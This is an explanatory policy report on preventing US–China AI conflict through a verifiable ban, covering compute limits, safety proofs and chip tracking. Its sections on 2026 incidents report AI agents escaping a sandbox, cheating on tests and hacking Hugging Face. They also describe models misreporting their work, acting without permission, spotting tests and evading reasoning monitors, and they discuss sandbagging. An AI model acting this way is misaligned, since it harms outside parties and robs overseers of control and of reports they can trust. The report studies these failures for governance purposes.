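# Preventing conflict over AI by guaranteeing that nobody builds a harmful one

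## How an AI race could end in conflict, and what a guarantee would have to cover

An AI arms race is a competition between states to build or use more powerful artificial intelligence than their rivals. The main one today is between the United States and China. RAND (2026), an American policy research institute, distinguishes five related races, including races to invent the most advanced systems, to turn AI into military power and to spread it through the economy. Leaders on both sides talk as if much else depends on the result. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) cites President Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls for taking the commanding heights of science and technology.

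Many people who study the AI race fear that it could end in war. One proposed remedy is a guarantee that nobody builds a harmful AI, so that no government has a reason to race or to strike first. A guarantee here means an assurance strong enough for rivals to act on, which in practice is a very high probability, not certainty. A harmful AI is one that could cause a catastrophe by design, through misuse, or because its makers lose control of it.

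A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training is the long computation that adjusts those numbers until the model does its tasks well. No engineer writes the model's behaviour line by line, which is one reason developers cannot fully predict it. The usual measure of a training run's size is its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the compute for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would need nearly seven weeks at full speed to do that many. Compute matters because models have improved steadily as it has grown. According to *AI and International Security* (Pruet,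 Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, the largest models now use more than ten billion times the compute of the largest models of 2010.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people across a wide range of tasks with some independence. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at practically all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration now causes confusion by using "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* noted that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, meant the older sense when he wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving.

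### Routes from a race to a war

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace all-out racing to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals. A mathematical model from RAND likewise compares the perceived gain from being first with the perceived risks of hurrying. The extreme form of that gain is a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest (2026) define in *Demonstrating Restraint* as a state's ability to get what it wants across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. It is unclear whether such an advantage is possible, because the capabilities behind it are speculative and the winner would also have to reduce the damage it could expect from retaliation to below a disastrous level.

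Suppose a government becomes convinced that a rival is a year or two away from building AI powerful enough to dominate it. Its leaders might expect their country to lose its independence after that, a fate Patell and Guest call "trampling". They may judge that war now, though terrible, would be better than helplessness later, and so attack the rival's data centres or the rival itself. Whether they start such a preventive war depends on what they believe. Karl Mueller argues in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that a disarming first strike with AGI may be technically impossible, but the fear that a rival is close to being able to launch one could still set off an attack.

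James Fearon, in the same collection, thinks such a strike is very nearly a fantasy, because nobody could rehearse it in the real world and a nuclear-armed defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Pruet and colleagues give a reason to be less sure of this. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as it does now, the field would make a century of progress in the following decade, and nuclear-armed submarines, which deter because nobody can find them, might become detectable. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but defence ministries have to plan for such possibilities.

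Published estimates of how likely a strike is differ a great deal. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, built a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive attack. The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applied it to three scenarios and found the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also found an attack relatively more likely from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a rival's monopoly, whereas the usual story has the laggard strike. There is also some doubt whether Chinese leaders share the American view of AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seems sceptical that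 today's language models will lead to superintelligence, though they could change their minds.

A guarantee that rivals believed would remove the reason for this strike, because nobody would be about to win. It would have to bind companies as well as governments, since foreign officers may not see much difference between them. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from a Google company, as a sign of American state power. The guarantee would not address fears about systems below the forbidden line. For example, research tools that a ban on superintelligence permits might lead to better submarine detection, so an admiral worried about his submarines would have the same worry with or without the ban.

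War could also start without anyone choosing it, for example if a machine error misled people. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً* ("An algorithmic error could ignite a war") relays an account from the American magazine The National Interest that on 26 September 2026 an AI-assisted intelligence report misidentified a Chinese ship in the Middle East and claimed that it carried material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces reportedly prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned that the report was wrong. The account is second-hand, and it is unclear how much of the mistake was the software's.

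In the other version, an AI system acts outside its orders. On the second day of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that same month, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert, in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), used the case to ask whether an AI could start a war that no one wanted. Australia is an American ally, but if the servers had belonged to the Chinese military, officials in Beijing would have had to decide, probably fast, whether Washington had ordered the intrusion.

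Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about what makes such mistakes more likely. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, murky period before AGI, when governments misjudge what their rivals have, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because it rewards companies and countries for cutting corners on safety. A guarantee would help with both problems by slowing the race and forcing some openness about who is building what.

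The guarantee would do much less about the accidents themselves. Both of the September incidents involved AI that already exists, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deliberately keeps existing AI in use. The guarantee removes the worst future case, a far more capable system that acts on its own and that nobody can switch off. Ordinary military AI would remain, and its errors would need other remedies, which are weak so far. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September has no means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that concrete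 scenarios showing how AI errors could trigger or prolong a war are still lacking, so the size of this remaining risk is hard to judge.

A state that won the race could use its decisive advantage to disarm its rivals or dictate terms to them. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it self-defeating, because a weapon powerful enough to be worth racing for would also give rivals a reason to fight, may escape its makers' control, and could undermine liberal democracy at home. On that view, the winner might be an AI that nobody controls rather than a state. Fearon would reply that even a state with enormous advantages from AGI cannot safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, but this offers little protection to countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector.

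A guarantee deals with this danger better than with the others, for as long as it lasts. If nobody builds the forbidden system, nobody has that kind of victory to exploit. But a state could still press whatever lead it has in permitted AI, conventional arms or industry, and old quarrels would carry on. China's claim to Taiwan is the obvious example. A rule about superintelligence wouldn't settle who governs the island, and because Taiwan's factories make most of the world's AI chips, a regime that depends on tracking chips may make the island matter more. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last, perhaps for decades, until researchers can show that superintelligence would be safe. When it ends, the question of who builds superintelligence first will return.

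### Why one safe AI is not enough

Most work on AI safety aims to make a particular system safe, for instance by giving it good goals or by confining it. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) calls this a local solution. A global solution ensures that no unsafe AI exists anywhere on Earth. The paper sorts global solutions into four groups according to how many advanced AIs there will be and what place humans will have among them.

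- No AI: governments ban advanced AI, or restrict something that its builders cannot do without. Turchin and colleagues suggest chip factories, of which they counted around 200 in the world.
- One AI: the first superintelligent system prevents anyone from building another. It becomes what philosophers call a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rival able to challenge it.
- Many AIs: a network of systems polices its own members and stops any rogue, rather as an immune system stops a cancerous cell.
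- Humans inside AI: people merge with the machines, through implants or simulated minds, so that there is no separate AI to control.

A guarantee that nobody builds a harmful AI would mostly be a kind of ban, though a single dominant AI or a network of AI police might in theory deliver it too. Turchin and colleagues rejected the "no AI" group of approaches. They thought a ban would be unethical, because it would forgo AI's benefits, and ineffective, because the pressure to build AI is so intense. Scher and colleagues openly accept the loss of benefits and answer that the halt should end once the danger does. They have less of an answer to the pressure to build, since they concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

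Building a safe AI does not stop someone else from building an unsafe one. *The second system problem*, by the blogger dynomight, illustrates this with a short story. One person carefully builds an AI and solves the extremely hard problem of making it harmless. Another sees how good it is and sloppily builds their own, which is unsafe, and everyone dies. If AI is dangerous by default, someone must also make sure that nobody ever builds an unsafe one anywhere.

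One side could use its safe AI to guard against another side's unsafe one. But dynomight points out that many ways of making an AI safe, such as limiting its abilities, allowing it only to answer questions or shutting it off from the world, also make it a poor guardian against a system without those limits. The plan therefore requires that the guardian stop everyone else from building their own AI, that its head start last, or that making it safe not reduce its abilities. Stopping everyone else risks war. Turchin and colleagues note that if the first such guardian is American and its task includes preventing a Chinese one, its actions could count as an act of war, and a rival who saw it coming might strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons.

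A reader's comment under the essay draws the opposite lesson from the story. The commenter thinks that preventing harmful AI is basically impossible in the long run and that trying will burden ethical builders more than the underground ones who evade the rules, so the effort should go into resilience, such as tracking new pathogens. This is a good objection to any ban that relies on developers' goodwill. It is weaker against controls on something underground builders also need, such as the thousands of chips a frontier model currently requires, though it would get stronger if frontier models stopped needing so many.

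A guarantee that covers only some countries would only delay the development of harmful AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### How strong the guarantee must be

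A small calculation shows how much the word "guarantee" asks for. Take ten actors, companies or states, that could build the forbidden system. The figure is an illustration, although Turchin and colleagues reckoned in 2019 that most AI research came from around ten major companies. Give each actor a 1 percent chance of building the system in any one year, and run the agreement for twenty years. That makes 200 actor-years. If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody builds it is

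(1 − p)^(actors × years) = 0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

or about 13 percent. A 99 percent record per actor per year sounds excellent, and yet this agreement has an even chance of failing within seven years.

For a 90 percent chance that nobody builds the system over 200 actor-years, each actor's yearly chance of building it must be at most 1 − 0.9^(1/200), or about 0.05 percent. That is one failure in some 1,900 actor-years. For a 99 percent chance, the limit is about 0.005 percent. Doubling the number of actors or years squares the probability of success, so 13 percent becomes less than 2 percent. If the yearly chance stays constant and above zero, the probability that nobody ever builds the system falls toward zero, which is a reason to want a halt that lasts only as long as the danger, or a risk that shrinks each year.

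No actor has to be that virtuous, because good reasons to comply and good policing can substitute for each other up to a point. An actor's yearly chance of building the system is its chance of trying multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds before anyone stops it. Detection and enforcement together must stop about 95 in 100 attempts if each actor has a 1 percent chance of trying in a given year, and about 99 in 100 if each has a 5 percent chance.

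These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the actors fail independently, which is probably false. If each actor's average risk stays the same, success is more likely when failures happen together. Suppose the same events tempt every actor at once, so that in any year either all ten build the system or none does. Each actor's yearly chance of building it is still 1 percent, but there are now only 20 chances to fail instead of 200, so the probability of success rises to 0.99^20, or 82 percent.

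These chances may not be independent. A published discovery that tempts everybody may also make the system cheaper to build, raising both the yearly chance and the number of capable actors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Suspicion can also raise the chance for many actors at once. Suppose an agreement holds every actor to the 0.05 percent standard for ten years, until a rumour of cheating persuades the others that they are being left behind, and their yearly chance rises to 1 percent for the remaining ten. The probability of success over the twenty years falls from 90 percent to about 35, even if the rumour was false. This is the most worrying failure of independence for a guarantee meant to stop a race, because fear of a rival's project drives the race in the first place.

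Rivals also cannot see the true probability, so they act on their own estimates. A guarantee that is 90 percent reliable may prevent no strike at all if frightened military leaders think it is only 50 percent reliable. The evidence has to reach the people who would order a strike. The nuclear precedent suggests how hard it is to make a guarantee complete. The Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed it, and North Korea, which left it, all have the bomb. Scher and colleagues hold that with superintelligence, a breakout, meaning a dash to build it in defiance of the agreement, must not happen even once.

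Getting the yearly chance that low requires several things at once. The parties need a rule on what is forbidden that is clear enough for inspectors to apply and broad enough to cover systems that become dangerous by accident. They need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. They need limits on research, since better methods let fewer chips do the same work, and on the spread of finished models. They must be able to find a secret project early enough to stop it. Rivals must have reasons to join and to stay, even when they suspect each other. Someone must also be able to stop a violator without starting a war.

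## Deciding which AI systems are forbidden

A treaty that simply banned "harmful AI" would not tell inspectors how to decide which systems are forbidden. They would need a test that identifies harmful systems before anyone runs them, since the guarantee is meant to prevent a catastrophe. The test also has to give the same answer to people who distrust each other. If American and Chinese inspectors examined the same project and disagreed about whether the rule allowed it, each side could take the disagreement as evidence of cheating.

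When someone builds an AI to do harm, or misuses one, the harm starts with that person's intention, which can't be found in the model's parameters. A defender can use a model that is very good at finding software flaws to fix them, while a criminal can use the same model to break in. A government that built it as a weapon could truthfully call it a tool for finding flaws. If nobody can control the system, there is no bad intention to find. So instead of intent, the test must consider what the system will do, what it is able to do, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, or how much computation its makers used to train it.

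### Why no program can test every program

The most direct test would be a program that takes any AI and any situation and predicts whether the AI would harm people. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no such program can exist, and the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published a version of the argument in 2021. The argument rests on a result that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s about the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

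In modern terms, Turing showed that no program can always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. If such a program H existed, someone could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H predicts halting and halting if H predicts looping. When D is given its own text, H's prediction is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

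Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm exists. For any program R and input D, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then runs a short routine that harms people. T runs sealed off from the world, so the routine is the only possible source of harm.
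3. HaltHarm reaches the routine only if T finishes. It therefore harms people if T halts on I and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts on I, and this works for every T and every I.
5. Turing proved that no program can reveal that, so Harm cannot exist.

A guard that lets a program run only when it would do no harm needs Harm as a component, so a perfect guard cannot exist either. This last step assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, as a general-purpose computer can.

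Banning superintelligence instead of harm runs into the same problem. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result by showing that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. But the theorem applies only to what a program computes, so an inspector can still check how long the program is or how many operations went into making it.

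*On Controllability of AI* (2020), by Roman Yampolskiy, is pessimistic about containing powerful AI, but it points out that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. The proof shows that no single test works for all programs, but a particular program may still have a proof of safety. For example, a program that prints one word and stops is clearly harmless, and engineers can write more useful programs in restricted ways that make proofs possible.

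Inspectors could also use a test with a third answer, "not proven", and forbid any program that receives it. If the proofs are sound, they would allow no harmful programs, but they would also forbid many harmless ones. Turing's result rules out only a test that always finishes and never wrongly allows or forbids a program.

Alfonseca and colleagues use a puzzle about tiny programs to show how hard such proofs can be. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it halts. When they wrote, the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state program with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the record. A few programs needed proofs of their own. People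 can therefore succeed case by case where no general method exists. But this took decades for programs small enough to write on a postcard, and a modern AI model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

Engineers already use formal verification to prove things about restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues think this cannot help with superintelligence, because people would want such a machine to work on epidemics and poverty, with powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as its input. Their argument is about usefulness and is fairly convincing, since a system simple enough to prove safe may not be the one that governments are racing to build. That leaves a treaty with the unattractive option of forbidding every powerful general system until somebody finds a way to prove one safe.

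### Requiring a proof of safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and other researchers, defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components together produce this guarantee. A world model describes how the AI's environment behaves, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model need not describe everything, but it should cover all future effects that are relevant to the specification, and where there is uncertainty it should err towards assuming too many possible effects.

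For example, the specification for an AI that controls railway signals could be that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. The world model covers the track, the signals and the longest distance a loaded train needs to stop. The verifier checks that no sequence of signals the AI could send would put two trains on the same stretch. This does not contradict Turing, because the engineers choose a controller with the proof in mind and reject any design the verifier cannot handle.

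A treaty on harmful AI would first have to define harm, which is less exact than a condition such as "two trains on one track". Alfonseca and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a machine ordered to maximise happiness destroys life on Earth and runs fast computer simulations of happy thoughts instead. The order was clear but left out most of what the people who gave it cared about. Their impossibility proof sets this problem aside by supposing that somebody has already written perfect rules. Even then there would be no universal test for harm, and proving that a particular system is harmless would still require a definition.

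Rival states would also disagree about whose harm counts. An AI that greatly improved US missile defence would look protective to the United States but threatening to China, because it could weaken China's ability to retaliate. A narrower specification avoids some of this disagreement. Both governments could probably agree that a system must never copy itself to outside computers or break out of its test environment. But a proof that a system cannot do these things is worth little if the world model omits a flaw in the computers, including one that nobody has found yet.

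Proofs have become easier to produce, which is the best news for this approach. In November 2026 the Brazilian magazine Exame reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Anthropic's Claude (*Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, "New AIs are already too powerful to release"). The communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, said they had verified it, according to the article. If AI can produce proofs that hard, the verifier may stop being the bottleneck, but the specification and the world model would remain obstacles. Exame adds that the check certifies one piece of mathematics and doesn't show whether the model is safe for other uses.

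### What OpenAI could not certify in 2026

Developers currently rely on testing instead of proof, and in July 2026 a test itself caused harm. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software when working as agents, which take many actions in a row without a person directing each one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer while working inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no general internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

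Agents that were stuck on those tasks left messages for one another on an internal software server, used flaws in that server to reach the internet, and searched for the answers. From 10 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

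Nobody had built these models to attack Hugging Face or told them to. Most of the agents on the message board had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating. Many carried on because they had read that the scoring also checked whether they had found the answer in the intended way, but OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check this. A reviewer asked beforehand to list how these models might cause harm would probably not have thought of a false belief about how a test was scored.

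The test conditions also mattered a great deal. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it gives customers. When it later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for OpenAI's customers, but it complicates a treaty, because nobody can determine whether a model is harmful without specifying the setup. A certificate could cover a model together with its safeguards, but this would not work for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, because users can remove the safeguards.

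Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs of models breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. It believes that its monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if they had been running on this test, though this is the company's own judgement of its tools after the fact. The research groups METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page outside analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the analysis did not cover the missed warnings of May.

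OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and restarted a large run on 28 August under new requirements. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals a loss-of-control scare"), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays OpenAI's account that on 20 September another model, a research model in training, used a flaw in the network configuration to gain limited internet access, and that the company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

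The second case of 2026 went better. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model deceived more than its predecessor did, sometimes misreporting what it had or had not done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's tests of alignment, meaning whether a system follows human intent, caught the problem before release, but they did not sort the model clearly into harmful or harmless. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that safety always involves a trade-off. A bar that a company sets for its own product, and weighs against the product's usefulness,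 falls far short of what China would accept as proof.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, went on sale on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. These last two findings make the alignment results less reliable, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

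OpenAI does not claim more than this. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR and three other outside groups would begin to evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from within the company. These problems are good evidence that a leading developer with strong reasons to certify its systems cannot yet do so. They are weak evidence on whether OpenAI is more or less careful than its competitors, because they come from one company that has published an unusual amount about them.

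### A limit on training compute

Scher and colleagues avoid having to judge which systems are harmful by limiting the size of training runs instead. Their draft agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. A thousand H100 chips at full speed would pass the lower threshold in under three hours and the upper one in about twelve days.

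The upper line is strict enough that two models anyone can already download exceed it. DeepSeek-R1 is at about four times the limit, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B is at five times, with about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The existing models would stay in use, but DeepSeek could not train a replacement on the same scale, even to update its knowledge. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set its main threshold for general-purpose models ten times higher, at 10²⁵ operations, and developers who cross it take on extra duties instead of facing a ban.

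Scher and colleagues set the limit on training compute low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Methods also improve every year, so the same limit will permit more capable models later. They also want to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, because once a model exists that can do catastrophic damage, controlling training is no longer enough. The parties would then have to police what every large group of chips is running, which would be far more intrusive.

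Compute has two practical advantages as a test. It concerns how a model was made, so Rice's theorem is not an obstacle, and outsiders can calculate its upper limit. A building with a thousand H100s cannot perform more than about 10²⁴ operations in twelve days, whatever its owner says about the purpose. Finding the buildings and checking what the chips are doing is hard, but American and Chinese inspectors with the same chip count would calculate the same limit.

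Size is only a proxy for danger, and the July attack shows one of the gaps. OpenAI names as a main driver of the incident the very large amount of computation its agents used while working on their tasks, long after most of the training was over. Separate agents then pooled their effort through a message board. Scher and colleagues concede that letting a model reason for longer to get better results, an approach that took off with OpenAI's o-series models, weakens a rule that counts only training. They think the agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, but that its prospects get worse with delay.

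The rule also does nothing about models that already exist, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Different methods of building AI might need far less compute, and Scher and colleagues say their agreement would fail if such a method succeeded and research were not limited. Small specialised models could be dangerous too. A system trained only on biological data to help design pathogens might stay below 10²² operations and escape inspectors' notice, even though its makers built it to do harm. The compute rule is aimed mainly at loss of control over very capable general systems, and it covers deliberate harm and misuse only where these require a large model.

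The ban would also stop a lot of harmless work. A better translator, a tutor or a model for reading medical scans would become illegal if its training run were big enough. The draft agreement makes exceptions for safe, application-specific uses such as self-driving cars. These would allow some of this work, but inspectors would again have to judge what a system is for, which the compute limit was meant to avoid. They would have to decide, for example, whether a large model that predicts how objects move is really for cars or could also guide missiles. Exceptions are safest when they depend on something measurable, such as a restricted kind of training data, and most dangerous when they depend on what the developer says the system is for.

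### Rules based on capability or on risk

A rule based on capability would forbid systems that can do certain dangerous things, whatever their size. This is closer to what governments fear, since it would forbid the small pathogen model and allow the large translator. Companies already apply capability rules to themselves. OpenAI sorts its models by how dangerous their abilities are in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI still released it, with its strongest safeguards so far. A treaty that aims to reassure rivals would need a capability threshold to trigger a halt, not just precautions.

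The main objection is that inspectors can only measure an ability once the system has it. By then the forbidden system exists, someone could steal or secretly copy it, and measuring the ability may itself be dangerous, as it was in July. A developer could instead test at intervals during training and stop at the first bad sign. OpenAI's investigation offers some support for this, since it found that complex cheating had become more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the July model. But OpenAI only recognised the pattern afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Scher and colleagues see no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and the plan would fail if one appeared suddenly between two tests.

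The measurements can also be too high or too low. In July, agents cheated to get answers, and the scoring did not check for this, so a raw score would have overstated their skill at the intended task. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do worse, so its score would understate what it can do. A developer that wanted to stay under a legal limit would have a motive to train its models to do this. Inspectors from a rival state could guard against it only by running their own tests on the model, which would require close access to one of the other side's most valuable secrets.

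Rules based on risk go further and depend on how likely a system is to cause a catastrophe, all things considered. This is the ideal test in principle, and the probability limit in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* would be one way to satisfy it. In practice, a developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to IT之家's summary of *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI policy statement of November 2026, OpenAI now asks for such cases, with stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

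Very small probabilities are extremely hard to demonstrate. Suppose a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 2,000 trials. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials would be

(1 − 1/2000)ⁿ

and this falls to 5 percent only at about 6,000 trials. The testers therefore need roughly 6,000 trials in a row without a single failure. For a limit of one in a million they need about three million. Even this assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the system behaves the same in a test as outside it. The hundredfold difference that OpenAI found between two setups shows how badly the second assumption can fail, and nobody can run even one realistic trial of a system taking over the world.

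That leaves expert judgement, and experts differ widely. Scher and colleagues collect several estimates of the danger from AI as a whole. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most respondents put the chance below 10 percent. If specialists disagree this much about the whole field, two hostile governments are unlikely to agree on a figure for one system, especially when that figure determines who must stop.

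Training compute is the most workable basis for the ban itself, because a crude rule that both rivals can check is more useful to them than a better one that they would argue about. Capability tests could supplement the compute rule. In the monitored band between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already has inspectors confirm that developers use only approved training methods. Inspectors could also test the finished models for dangerous abilities, and a bad result would be a reason to lower the threshold. The draft lets the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, which also creates a risk. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and either could press for a higher threshold whenever it believed it would gain more from the extra compute.

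## Counting and controlling the chips

A limit on training compute works only if the parties know where the computing power is and what it is being used for. Training an AI takes data, methods and chips. Chips are the easiest of these to control because someone has to buy, house and power them, while anyone can copy a dataset or send a new method abroad in minutes. Frontier models need thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100 chips at around $500,000 in 2025, and note that one H100 draws about as much power as an average American home.

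Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them, probably in only two or three plants. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips, so controls on these companies would not cover every chip.

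Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* adds that this hardware needs over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. The estimate is out of date by now. Epoch AI found in October that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and the Google TPU chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone had the computing power of 2 million H100s.

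Most AI computing power would be easy to find, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But if inspectors missed 1 percent of 15 million chips, the missing 150,000 could do 10²⁴ operations in under two hours at half speed. That is the most computation the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows in a training run. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, so the treaty doesn't simply wait for newly made chips, all of them tracked, to outnumber the old ones.

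### Registering old chips and following new ones

Under the draft treaty, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips above a set size and put it in a facility that inspectors can monitor. The government would give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and how they are connected, and update it every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, since somebody might repair it.

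Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring. Smaller clusters would move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would start with compulsory declarations and compare them with several years of sales records from chip designers and server companies. They would also need other ways to look for sites deliberately left out of the declarations.

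The 120-day deadline is probably too short. The treaty's text applies it to every cluster above the limit, but the timetable in its appendix allows two years to bring the smallest ones under monitoring. Scher and colleagues say that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, that they are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

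For new chips, monitoring would start when a factory makes the processor or its memory. It would continue through packaging, testing, server assembly and sale until someone installs the chip in a declared facility. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. Selling chip-making machines would require the consent of both the United States and China, even between members, because a country could join, build up factories and then leave.

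The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for inspecting chip factories. For thirteen years it let American and Soviet inspectors wait at the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles big enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to recognise from the outside, so inspectors would have to work inside the factory. There they could tell an AI chip from a phone chip made by much the same process, because the AI chip has much more fast memory.

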